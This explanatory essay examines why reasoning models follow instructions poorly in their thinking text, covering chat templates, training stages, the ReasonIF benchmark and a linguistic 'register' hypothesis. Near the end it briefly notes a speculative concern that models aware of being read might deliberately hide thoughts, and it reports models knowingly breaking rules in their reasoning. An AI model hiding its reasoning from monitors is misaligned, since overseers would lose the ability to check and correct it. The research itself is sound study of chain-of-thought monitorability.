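# Why instructions may not carry over to a reasoning model's thinking text: the register hypothesis

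## How a reasoning model's text is divided, trained and addressed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given an arithmetic problem or a bug to fix, it first writes a passage, from a few words to many pages long, that restates the problem, tries an approach and often checks the result. Engineers call this passage a reasoning trace, a scratchpad or a chain of thought. A plainer name is *thinking text*. The *response* is what the model then writes for the user.

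People can give instructions about both parts, such as to answer without commas or to think in French. Reasoning models have often followed such instructions far less well in thinking text than in the response. The *register hypothesis* is one explanation. It holds that thinking text is a different variety of language, closer to private notes than to a reply, and that the habit of following instructions, which models learned in training for replies, does not carry over to it. The hypothesis takes its central idea from linguistics and applies it to text that exists because of a file format and a training recipe.

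### One string, cut into parts

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and the cycle repeats. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, all language models work this way, whether or not they were trained for chat.

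A conversation has to be converted into a single string before a model can continue it. The chat template does this by joining the messages end to end in a fixed format, with delimiters marking where each part opens or closes. Most delimiters are control tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that carry structure instead of wording. The choice of delimiters is arbitrary, but a model has to be given the ones it was trained with. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in a pair of markers and the other labels every speaker, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue writing the user's message.

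Reasoning models need one more division, between thinking text and response. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, separates the two with a pair of "think" tags inside the assistant's turn, according to Qwen's *核心概念* ("Core concepts"). OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format named harmony (OpenAI, 2025). Every harmony message has a header that names a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and the header of an assistant message can also name a channel. Thinking text goes to the *analysis* channel, the response goes to the *final* channel, and most calls to outside tools go to a third channel, *commentary*.

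OpenAI's guide gives a very short exchange as an example. The table shows the whole string in order, with the markers described in words, and the same exchange in Qwen3's template for comparison.

| Stretch of the string | Think tags (Qwen3) | Harmony (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | marker that opens a turn; the word "user" | marker that opens a message; the word "user"; marker that ends the header |
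| Question | What is 2 + 2? | What is 2 + 2? |
| Between question and thinking text | marker that closes the turn; marker that opens a turn; the word "assistant"; opening think tag | marker that closes the message; marker that opens a message; the word "assistant"; channel marker; the word "analysis"; marker that ends the header |
| Thinking text | User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. | User asks: "What is 2 + 2?" Simple arithmetic. Provide answer. |
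| Between thinking text and response | closing think tag; blank line | marker that closes the message; marker that opens a message; the word "assistant"; channel marker; the word "final"; marker that ends the header |
| Response | 2 + 2 = 4. | 2 + 2 = 4. |
| After the response | marker that closes the turn | marker that stops generation |

Think tags separate the thinking from the answer within a single assistant turn, while the harmony format puts them in two assistant messages, each with its own label.

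In the harmony example, the software supplies everything up to the word "assistant", and the model writes the rest, including the markers. Other templates supply some of the markers too. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* shows that the template of QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, supplies the opening think tag, so every turn starts inside thinking text. Qwen3's template can instead insert an empty pair of think tags, after which the model goes straight to the response. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the open Olmo 3 models, used the same technique to separate the effect of writing thinking text from the effect of the trained weights.

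The markers enclose only ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) explains that when the model produces the marker for the analysis channel, a parser (a small program that reads the output as it arrives) diverts what follows into a separate stream. He describes where the model puts its working as "a learned convention".

Both templates drop old thinking text from the conversation once the response is finished, except in chains of tool calls, so a later turn normally continues from earlier responses alone. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI tells developers not to show raw thinking text to end users. OpenAI did not train this text to the safety standards of responses, and it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's own instructions. OpenAI recommends showing a summary by a second model instead, and describes the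 raw text as meant for analysis and safety research.

### From base model to reasoning model

Developers train these models in stages, and the stages treat the two parts differently. The fullest public account comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data for every step of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, many of them from web crawls and academic PDFs. In pretraining, every token is a target, meaning that the model predicts it and training adjusts the model to make that token more probable next time. The resulting base model has learned to continue documents of all kinds. According to Qwen's documentation, its base models do not know the chat template.

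Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on instruction data and thinking text before post-training began. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included both in "midtraining", a further 100 billion tokens of training, so the boundary between base model and assistant is less clean than the name "base model" suggests.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues. Olmo 3's thinking model was trained on about 2.3 million examples, each pairing a prompt with a completion made up of thinking text and then a response. Most of the completions came from two existing reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The new model learns to imitate both the thinking text and the response token by token. Before training, Ettinger and colleagues used a program to test whether the generated text obeyed any checkable instructions in the prompt, and they removed examples that failed.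 They also removed examples with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or too many Chinese characters in the thinking text.

Preference training uses pairs of completions to the same prompt and makes the preferred completion more probable relative to the rejected one. The Olmo team built 200,000 pairs by having a large model, Qwen3 32B, write the preferred completions and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected ones. The team collected no preference judgments and treated the larger model's completion as the better one. Both models had thinking switched on, so each completion included thinking text as well as a response. The contrast between the completions mattered more than the preferred examples themselves. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the model to imitate the preferred completions directly, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training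 it on the pairs instead raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9.

Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The model writes its own completions, something grades them, and training makes the better-graded ones more likely. Both Olmo 3 and DeepSeek's R1 use versions of a method called group relative policy optimization, which runs as follows. The model answers the same question several times. Each output gets a reward *r*, and the method turns it into an advantage,

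*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at a sum earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then *m* and *s* are both 0.5, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. (Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division by *s*. In this they follow a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues, whose reason was that dividing gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions.) Training then pushes up the probability of the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest.

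Training assigns one advantage to the whole output, so every token shares the same value, including tokens of thinking text that the grader may never have seen. Training can therefore change thinking text without grading it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Neither reward depended on how the thinking text read. This comes close to *outcome-only reinforcement learning*, in which the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and the thinking text is not graded. The thinking text still grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

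For R1 itself, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek added graders that scored different parts of the text. One reward model, trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a judge would prefer, scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A second reward model scored harmlessness over the thinking text and summary together. Another reward applied specifically to the thinking text and measured the share of its words in the intended language. DeepSeek added it because the model kept mixing English and Chinese.

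Olmo 3's last training stage used about 105,000 prompts. Programs compared mathematical answers with a reference solution and ran code against test cases, and another language model scored general chat. About 30,000 of the prompts included up to five checkable instructions each, and an output received a reward only if it satisfied all of them.

Ettinger and colleagues removed the thinking text before scoring, so the scores cover only the response. On IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, the smaller Olmo 3 thinking model scored 77.9 after training on the example dialogues, 75.9 after preference training and 88.2 after reinforcement learning.

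### Register and addressee

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, whereas a dialect is tied to the people who speak it. For example, a doctor writes "pt c/o SOB" in a patient's chart but tells the patient's daughter that her father has been short of breath. The linguist T. B. W. Reid introduced the term in 1956. M. A. K. Halliday, who did much to spread it, and Ruqaiya Hasan later described the situation by three features. *Field* is what is going on, including the subject matter. *Tenor* is who takes part and how they relate to one another. *Mode* is the text's purpose, such as teaching or persuading, and how it is delivered, including whether it is spoken or written, improvised or prepared. The doctor's two statements have nearly the same field but differ in tenor and mode.

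The same description fits a reasoning model's output. Thinking text and the response share a field, since both concern the user's question. The response has a clear tenor because it addresses the user, but it is harder to say whom the thinking text addresses. None of this is a measurement, though. Linguists still disagree about how to define register, and they find that varieties of language differ gradually, although the word suggests separate categories.

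*Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) offers a theory of tenor, arguing that style is essentially a speaker's response to an audience. Bell's evidence included two New Zealand radio stations that shared a studio and some newsreaders. These newsreaders read the same kind of news on both stations, but their pronunciation shifted toward the speech of each station's listeners. In Bell's scheme, the *addressee*, the person the speaker is talking to, has the most influence. Auditors, whom the speaker acknowledges but doesn't address, have less, and overhearers have less still. In these terms, the user is the addressee of a model's response, and a safety researcher who later reads the thinking text is at most an overhearer.

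In *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Vygotsky (1934) studied children who talk to themselves as they play, and concluded that this talk gradually goes silent and becomes inner speech, which is addressed only to the speaker. He thought inner speech differed from ordinary speech in grammar as well as sound. Its main rule is to drop the subject of the sentence and keep the predicate, which is what the sentence says about the subject. In his example, people waiting for the "B" tram say "It's coming", or just "B", rather than "The 'B' tram for which we have all been waiting is coming". They can do this because everyone there already knows the subject, as a person thinking always does.

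Vygotsky placed writing at the opposite end. The reader is somewhere else and does not share the writer's situation, so written language spells everything out. A private notebook is hard to place because it is written, but its reader already knows the subject. Vygotsky's findings also complicate the idea of speech for oneself. When he put children among strangers, in a far corner of the room or alone, their talk to themselves fell on average to about a sixth of its earlier level. He inferred that young children have not yet fully separated talking for themselves from talking for others.

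*Inner Speech*, a research review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), describes the "note-form" quality that Vygotsky identified in inner speech, but also reports Fernyhough's later proposal that inner speech has a condensed and an expanded form. In his account, people use the condensed form by default. Under stress or on a hard task, they shift toward the expanded form, which keeps much of the sound and back-and-forth of real conversation.

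A sum shows how the wording changes with the reader. Here is 17 × 6 as private notes:

> 17 × 6. 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, so 102. Check: 20 × 6 = 120, minus 18. 102, good.

And as an explanation to somebody else:

> You can multiply 17 by 6 by splitting 17 into 10 and 7. Ten sixes make 60 and seven sixes make 42, which gives 102. To check this, you can subtract the three extra sixes, or 18, from 20 × 6 = 120.

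The arithmetic is the same in the notes and the explanation. The writer of the notes doesn't mention the method, because they already know it, and doesn't explain where the 18 in "minus 18" came from. They write "Good" for their own benefit. The explanation addresses the reader as "you" and gives a purpose before the first step. It offers the check to the reader, whereas in the notes the writer checked because they were unsure.

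OpenAI's example for 2 + 2 resembles the notes. "Simple arithmetic" has no subject or verb, and the user appears in the third person. DeepSeek's examples are less clipped. To produce training data for easy sums, the company gave an earlier model a worked 5 + 4, once as thinking text and once as a response. The thinking text opens "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4" and continues in complete sentences. The response opens "We are asked to calculate the sum of 5 and 4" and goes on to bold headings, numbered steps and a boxed result. Another sample response, for 1 + 2, starts with "Sure!" The thinking text differs from these responses in that it uses "I", has no formatting and addresses no reader. DeepSeek's instructions for generating data also asked for thinking text in a conversational tone, in short paragraphs and without technical formatting, and for worked solutions that were well formatted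 and free of colloquial language.

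## The gap in compliance and the hypothesis that explains it by register

Thinking text and responses also differ in how often they follow instructions. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open models the same questions and instructions twice, applying each instruction once to the thinking text and once to the response. On average, 15.6% of the thinking texts complied, compared with 57.3% of the responses.

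### The ReasonIF benchmark

ReasonIF has 300 items, each pairing a question with one instruction. The questions come from five datasets: GSM8K (school word problems), AMC and AIME (American mathematics competitions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), and ARC-Challenge (school science).

The instructions fall into six types, with roughly 50 items each. They require the text to stay in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, be in JSON (a format for structured data), use only capital letters, or contain no commas. Software can check all of these. Scoring is all or nothing, so one comma in three thousand words of thinking text is a failure if the instruction forbids commas. The compliance rate is the share of texts that pass.

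A limit of 500 words is strict for one question and generous for another, so Kwon and colleagues set a separate word limit for each dataset. They ran gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, on the questions without any instruction and set each limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of its thinking texts. A model unaffected by the instruction would therefore pass about 20% of the time. That figure is exact only for gpt-oss-120b. The other five models had the same limits but typically think at greater length, so they would pass by chance less often.

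Besides gpt-oss-120b, Kwon and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. They left out closed models because their developers did not release the raw thinking text.

The last of the six, the large Qwen3 model, complied most often, in 78.7% of its responses and 25.0% of its thinking texts. Thinking texts complied less often than responses in every model, on every dataset and for every type of instruction. In 540 attempts, no model produced a thinking text in JSON or in capitals. The models could write JSON, since gpt-oss-120b used it in 75% of its responses when the instruction was about the response. Thinking texts complied more often with instructions about language, where every model scored above 27% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%.

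Compliance was lower on harder questions. For each model, Kwon and colleagues compared accuracy on the five datasets with compliance in thinking text, and the two tended to fall together. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none, averaged 0.784 and ranged from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.991 for gpt-oss-20b, but each model's figure rests on only five points, one per dataset. Compliance in responses seems to have fallen too. The compliance gap between the large Qwen3 model's responses and its thinking text was 69.8 percentage points on GSM8K but 26.2 on AIME, and it could hardly have narrowed that much unless compliance in responses fell steeply. Part of that fall may be an artifact of the 16,384-token cap on outputs, because a model that reaches the cap while it is still thinking never writes a response.

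In the test of thinking text, the model was told to think step by step and to format its reasoning according to the rule. In the test of the response, it was told to write out all its reasoning in the main response, inside a pair of tags labeled "externalized", and to format that reasoning according to the rule. Both tests concern reasoning, so the comparison is fairer than one between a long derivation and a bare answer. But by the time the model starts its response, it has already worked on the problem in its thinking text, so the response is a write-up. The two passages differ in style, addressee, position, probably length, and how much of the problem is still unsolved. The averages alone can't show which of these differences causes the gap in compliance.

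Other tests have found the same gap. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, scored six smaller models from the Qwen 3 and Phi 4 families on IFEval. Qwen 3 14B complied in 90% of cases in its answers and 38% in its thinking text. Within the Qwen 3 family, compliance rose from 70% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest in answers, but only from 34% to 38% in thinking text. Closed models also show low compliance. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for frontier models on a different set of instructions about thinking text.

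### The hypothesis in five steps

The register hypothesis attributes the gap to style and addressee. It can be laid out as a chain:

1. Training moves thinking text away from the assistant's voice, toward something like working notes.
2. The model treats thinking text as addressed to nobody.
3. Post-training taught the model to comply in text addressed to a user.
4. Thinking text has no such addressee, so it does not trigger the habit.
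5. *Recasting* the reasoning as response text, by changing its delimiters, its style, its addressee or all three, should therefore restore compliance.

Step 2 has some support in the training materials. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the prompt template for R1-Zero describes an assistant that first "thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer, so only the answer has a recipient.

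Kwon and colleagues print an output that also fits step 2. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for 10 + 5 and told it to reason in fewer than five words. Its thinking text began, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words." This sentence talks about the user in the third person. It restates the limit correctly but exceeds it, at twelve words.

Steps 3 and 4 are claims about conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one thing is given another. Let *C* stand for "the text complies" and *I* for "the prompt contains an instruction about this text". Step 3 then becomes

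*P*(*C* | *I*, reply) ≫ *P*(*C* | no *I*, reply).

In words, a reply is far more likely to meet the requirement when the user has asked for it than when the user hasn't. Step 4 becomes

*P*(*C* | *I*, notes) ≈ *P*(*C* | no *I*, notes).

In text that reads like notes, adding the instruction makes almost no difference. The right-hand side is the *accidental rate*, the share of texts that would have passed anyway. The benchmark is designed so that this rate is 20% for gpt-oss-120b on the word limit. For JSON it is almost zero. A low score in thinking text supports step 4 only if it is close to the accidental rate, so a score of 20% would be evidence of failure on the word limit but of partial success on JSON.

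Step 5 needs one more assumption. Recasting can work through style alone only if the position of the text stops mattering once its register is fixed:

*P*(*C* | *I*, reply, between the thinking markers) ≈ *P*(*C* | *I*, reply, after them).

ReasonIF sorts texts by position, and its 15.6% and 57.3% are the average compliance rates for the two positions, thinking text and response. Reading them as averages for two registers assumes that thinking text is notes and that responses are replies, which ReasonIF does not test.

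An obvious objection to step 4 is that text in a private style can still obey instructions. An assistant asked for a diary entry in capital letters will usually write one, although a diary is private and has no addressee. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the user ordered this entry and will receive it, so the recipient matters and private-sounding grammar has little effect. This answer is reasonable, but it splits the hypothesis into two versions. Rewriting thinking text in full, courteous sentences should raise compliance if style matters, but if the recipient matters, it may achieve nothing unless the model also treats the text as something it will hand over.

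### Four rival explanations

The simplest alternative to the register hypothesis is that models do not comply in thinking text because training never rewarded them for it. Olmo 3's instruction checks and R1's helpfulness grader covered only the response. Since the whole output shares one advantage, rewarding a compliant response also makes the thinking text before it more probable, even if that text broke the rule. Such training could teach a model to follow instructions only after the closing marker. Puerto and colleagues say low compliance in thinking text is expected for this reason. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, consider a similar explanation for why Anthropic's newer Claude models control their thinking text less well than earlier ones. They guess that the newer models went through more reinforcement learning, and that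 Anthropic may have put training pressure on the earlier models' thinking text but not on the later ones'.

Later training results fit this rival hypothesis. Compliance rose when Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on thinking text that followed instructions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, did its own fine-tuning and found that compliance rose for most ReasonIF instructions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can also increase control over thinking text.

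But a missing reward explains only why models did not learn directly to comply in thinking text. Assistants apply instructions to limericks, tax letters and code comments, and training is unlikely to have rewarded every combination of instruction and genre. If the habit spreads that widely, there must be some reason it does not extend to thinking text. The register hypothesis offers one, while the rival explanation needs an additional one, such as that the closing think tag is so regular a signal that the model learned to treat the text before and after it differently.

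Another explanation is that the model computes its answer partly by writing its thinking text. Each step becomes input for the next, so a rule about the writing is also a rule about the computation. There is evidence that thinking text influences answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), more than 99% of three models' responses originally contained a particular element. Inserting hints into the models' thinking text lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points, depending on the model and the hint.

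Formatting rules can damage this working. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that demanding JSON on a set of hard mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 36.2 percentage points for Anthropic's small Haiku model, 28.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 12.2 for GPT-4o. When the models could reason first and format afterward, Haiku regained 80% of the loss and GPT-4o-mini 87%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could therefore train models to disobey formatting rules. If some training prompts ask for a format, and attempts that obey it reach the right answer less often, those attempts earn less reward and become rarer.

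Interference would also explain why compliance and accuracy fall together as the questions in ReasonIF get harder, because a hard problem leaves less capacity for a rule about commas. It would also produce the negative correlation (−0.65) that Puerto and colleagues found between compliance in thinking text and accuracy in mathematics, across the models and fine-tuned versions they tested. In their tests the questions stay the same, and the versions that obey more tend to solve fewer of them. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Puerto and colleagues raised compliance with a small training set and suspect that overfitting (learning the examples too narrowly) caused some of the lost accuracy. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Li and colleagues find a related tension in mathematical tasks, where models that reason more effectively often have more trouble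 following the user's directions.

Interference does not seem to be inevitable. *The Format Tax* (2026) confirms that requests for structured output lower accuracy in most open-weight models, but finds almost no loss in recent closed ones. If a stronger model can reason in JSON without losing accuracy, interference does not explain why it would fail to do so when instructed.

Another possibility is that the model applies the instruction to the wrong text. ReasonIF's wording makes this mistake easy, because its rule on capitals starts "When reasoning, your response should be in English", which mentions both reasoning and response, and the main prompt never refers to the thinking markers. A model that took "reasoning" to mean the explanation it gives the user would not apply the rule to its thinking text, and would fail the test even if it were willing to comply. Kwon and colleagues themselves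 point out that models have no built-in way to tell which part of their output people call the reasoning trace. The problem is worse for the IFEval scores of Puerto and colleagues, who note that instructions in such datasets generally concern the final answer, so a model that ignores them while thinking may have understood them correctly.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether clearer wording would help by adding a sentence that told three models to put their reasoning only between the think tags. Compliance did not change significantly. They also gave all six models a second attempt after telling them that their thinking text had not followed the instruction. Average compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. Much of the gain came from the word limit, which models often met on the second attempt because they had less left to work out. OpenAI studied 13 models and observed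 that they often state in their thinking text that they are breaking the rule, then continue to break it. Misreading probably accounts for some failures in ReasonIF, but these models had evidently interpreted the rule correctly.

The last rival explanation is length. An instruction comes at the start of the conversation, and by the time a model has written thousands of tokens, most of what it conditions on is its own text, so the instruction's influence may weaken. A gap could appear even if its influence stayed constant, because the scoring is all or nothing. Suppose each sentence has a 99% chance of containing no comma, independently of the others. A text of *n* sentences then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 82% for a response of 20 sentences and 5% for a thinking text of 300. If the chance per sentence also falls as the text gets longer, long texts do even worse.

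Research on instructions about the response offers some support. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) divided the thinking text of five Qwen3 models into overlapping stretches and used a search-engine relevance model to score how closely each stretch related to the instruction. The highest-scoring stretch was usually in the first third. The instruction's influence may fade after that, or this may be ordinary planning, in which the model notes the requirement early and then turns to the problem. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models and found that step-by-step reasoning reduced compliance, in some cases because the model neglected a simple constraint.

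In ReasonIF, Kwon and colleagues adjusted the correlation between compliance and accuracy for the length of the thinking text. The correlation fell from 0.863 to 0.335 for the large Qwen3 model and from 0.387 to 0.101 for DeepSeek-R1, but barely changed for the two gpt-oss models. Length may therefore explain much of the effect of difficulty in some models and almost none in others, though five data points per model are too few for these figures to be reliable. Fading cannot explain R1's attempt at 10 + 5, which broke the rule in its first sentence.

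The accounts make different predictions, at least in their pure forms:

| Account | Recasting | Instruction type | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Compliance rises once the text reads as a reply to a user, even between the thinking markers | Every type stays near its accidental rate | The opening fails as often as the rest |
| No reward | A new style changes nothing; moving the text after the closing marker helps | Only features that training rewarded do well | No fading within a text |
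| Interference | No gain while the text still does the working; a large gain if it only writes up a finished solution | Rules that disturb the working fail; harmless rules succeed | Compliance falls with difficulty, even at equal length |
| Misreading | Compliance rises if the new form makes clear which text the rule covers | Every type stays near its accidental rate | No fading within a text |
| Fading | Only a shorter text helps | Rules about the end fail most | The text starts well and then lapses |

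The register account differs from the misreading account only on recasting. It differs most clearly from the lack-of-reward account when the style changes but the markers stay in place.

### What the instruction types show

If register alone explained the gap, models would fail to follow every kind of instruction in their thinking text, because whether a text has an addressee doesn't depend on whether the instruction concerns commas or French. The results seem at first to contradict this, with zeros for JSON and capitals but at least 27% compliance for language in every model.

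Accounting for accidental passes removes much of the contradiction. Fourteen of ReasonIF's 52 language items ask for English, so a model that always thinks in English passes 27% of the language items without following the instruction. The lowest language scores may therefore contain little or no real compliance. A model that ignored all 300 instructions would pass these fourteen items and up to eleven of the 53 with a word limit, for a total of up to about 8%, plus any no-comma items where its thinking text was short enough to have no commas. gpt-oss-20b scored 11%. The average of 15.6% leaves room for some real compliance, but less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

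DeepSeek-R1's perfect score on language cannot be an accident, because 38 of the items asked for thinking in French, Arabic, Russian, Chinese, Spanish or Hindi. R1's thinking text was no more addressed to a user on these items than on those that asked for capitals, so register cannot explain why R1 always followed the language instruction but never the one about capitals.

Reward can influence thinking text. DeepSeek applied its language reward to R1's thinking text on both reasoning and general tasks. Language is the only one of ReasonIF's six features that DeepSeek describes rewarding in thinking text, and the only one on which R1 is known to have succeeded every time. The reward doesn't exactly match the instruction, because thinking in Hindi about an English question at a user's request takes more than not mixing languages. Still, a model that has learned to keep its thinking text in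 one language can already do most of what is needed to follow the instruction.

A model that has written one sentence in French is likely to continue in French, and one that has started writing in capitals is likely to continue in capitals. If the only difficulty were starting to follow an instruction or continuing to follow it over a long text, models should follow the two instructions about equally often.

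Interference could explain this difference, because capitals split familiar words into rarer tokens and could disrupt the reasoning more than a change of language does. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance, and R1 complied anyway. Interference also can't explain why gpt-oss-20b never complied with the instruction to add a disclaimer, since a set phrase at the very end of the thinking text can't disrupt reasoning that is already finished. Its compliance rate was 0%, the same as for JSON and capitals. Fading or the lack of a reward could explain the missing disclaimer.

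This test rules out all but a weaker form of the register hypothesis. Text that reads like private notes can follow an instruction perfectly when training has rewarded the feature it asks for, so the probability in step 4, *P*(*C* | *I*, notes), depends on what the model learned to do in its notes, not on register alone. In the weaker form, a model falls back on the habits of the register it is writing in only when training hasn't covered the instruction. If this is right, a model that was never rewarded for capitals in its thinking text should start using them, without further training, when its reasoning takes the form of a reply.

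## How training shapes thinking text

Developers grade thinking text much less than responses, and some try not to grade it at all during reinforcement learning. This training therefore affects thinking text mostly indirectly, by rewarding the answers that the text leads to.

### What a reward for the answer does to compliance

Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, regardless of the thinking text. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, applied the same idea to everyday requests with no single correct answer. A reward model rated each response but not the thinking text.

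After this training, a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, still wrote different thinking texts. They were longer, listed the constraints on the answer and refined the plan for it. Training reinforces such habits when the responses that follow them get higher ratings. A thinking text that lists "under 200 words, no jargon" serves its purpose if the response is short and plain, even if the thinking text itself is long and technical.

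The same process can remove compliance. Suppose a training prompt contains a math problem and an instruction to think without commas. The model makes four attempts, two with commas in the thinking text and two without, and a program checks only the final answers. If each pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, with advantages of +1 and −1, the average advantage is zero for both pairs, so training neither encourages nor discourages compliance. A single group of attempts can favor one side by chance, but these differences tend to cancel out over many groups.

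Now suppose that avoiding commas makes the working slightly harder, and one of the two complying attempts goes wrong.

| Attempt | Thinking text | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | commas | right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | commas | right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | no commas | right | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | no commas | wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, or +0.58, and the wrong answer has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, or −1.73. The average advantage is +0.58 for attempts with commas and −0.58 for those without. Training therefore makes commas more likely, even though the program that assigned the rewards never checked for them. The Olmo team's version of the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its averages are +0.25 and −0.25.

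The example can be made general. Let *q* be the probability that the model complies, *p*₁ its accuracy when it complies and *p*₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. The average reward is *q* *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) *p*₀. If training adjusts the log-odds of complying, the average reward changes at the rate

*q*(1 − *q*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The sign of *p*₁ − *p*₀ determines whether training raises or lowers *q*. When compliance lowers accuracy, the difference is negative and *q* falls. The size of the effect depends on the factor *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest when the model complies half the time and about a twenty-fifth as large at a compliance rate of 1%. Training on answers would therefore weaken a common habit faster than a rare one, and it would be just as slow to build up a rare habit that helped. If no attempt ever complies, as with capitals and JSON in ReasonIF, training has no compliant attempts to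 compare with the others, so a reward for the answer cannot bring compliance back.

This indirect penalty disappears on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because every attempt earns the same reward whether or not the thinking contains commas. It also arises only if the training prompts contain instructions about thinking text, which plain mathematics problems don't. Prompts with instructions about the response could have a subtler effect. Olmo 3's graders checked only the response, so a model would have passed whether it dropped commas everywhere or only from the response. If thinking without commas made the response even slightly worse, training would teach the model to confine the rule to the response.

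Kwon and colleagues suspect that models follow instructions poorly in their thinking text because developers train them with large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable answers and give little attention to the reasoning that leads to those answers.

Training can make compliance rarer without a change of register. If complying lowered accuracy, this would happen even if the complying attempts in the table were written in courteous, complete sentences addressed to the user. Register can also change when complying has no effect on accuracy. A reward for the answer doesn't depend on whether the thinking text contains greetings, full sentences and the word "you". Thinking text can therefore lose these features because a terser style leads to the correct answer more reliably, or because nothing in the training preserves them.

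Training on prompts without any instructions about thinking text separates the two processes, because obeying such instructions cannot be indirectly penalized there. OpenAI came close to this test in work published in March 2026, which tracked a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's compliance with instructions about its thinking text fell by more than a factor of ten. If the training problems had no formatting rules attached, the model cannot have learned that obeying such rules lowered its reward. The drop must then have another cause, possibly a drift toward private notes or an increase in length. Thinking text often grows during this kind of training, as R1-Zero's did, and OpenAI also found that models complied less when it let them think for longer.

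### What developers left untrained

When Anthropic introduced extended thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it let users read the raw thinking text. In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic warned that this text might seem "more detached and less personal-sounding" than Claude's usual replies. The company had not applied its character training, which shapes Claude's personality and manner, to it. It wanted the model to be as free as possible in reaching the answer, even through incorrect or half-baked thoughts.

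This is the clearest statement from a developer that the two texts have different voices because of training. It only partly fits the first step of the register hypothesis. In that step, training moves thinking text away from the assistant's voice, whereas Anthropic describes training that changed the voice of the responses but not that of the thinking text. Character training also mostly affects tone, and Anthropic doesn't say that the thinking text missed the stages in which Claude learned to follow instructions. A person with a detached manner can still leave out commas when asked, so the statement explains the tone of Claude's thinking text better than it would explain a failure to follow instructions.

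Anthropic also worried, speculatively, that models might learn during training that people would read their thoughts, and might then think less predictably or deliberately hide some thoughts. In the terms of Bell's audience design, the reader could change from an overhearer to an auditor, someone whose presence the speaker takes into account.

OpenAI warns that thinking text does not meet the safety standards of responses, and the examples in its guide to the harmony format suggest that it expected the styles to differ too. In one code sample, a developer instructs the model to "Always respond in riddles" and a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The thinking text that follows contains no riddle: "We need to use get_current_weather tool." Somebody at OpenAI wrote this exchange to illustrate the format, so it is not evidence of how the model behaves, but it does suggest that the writer thought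 the instruction applied only to the response.

The guide also has an example of a preamble, OpenAI's term for text that the model writes for the user before it has finished working. In it, the model writes a bold heading, "Action plan", then three numbered steps and a line to announce that work will begin. A sample of thinking text from a similar point in another exchange reads "Need to use function get_current_weather." Both samples come before the final response and concern what the model will do next, but the user will read the preamble, and it is laid out like a reply.

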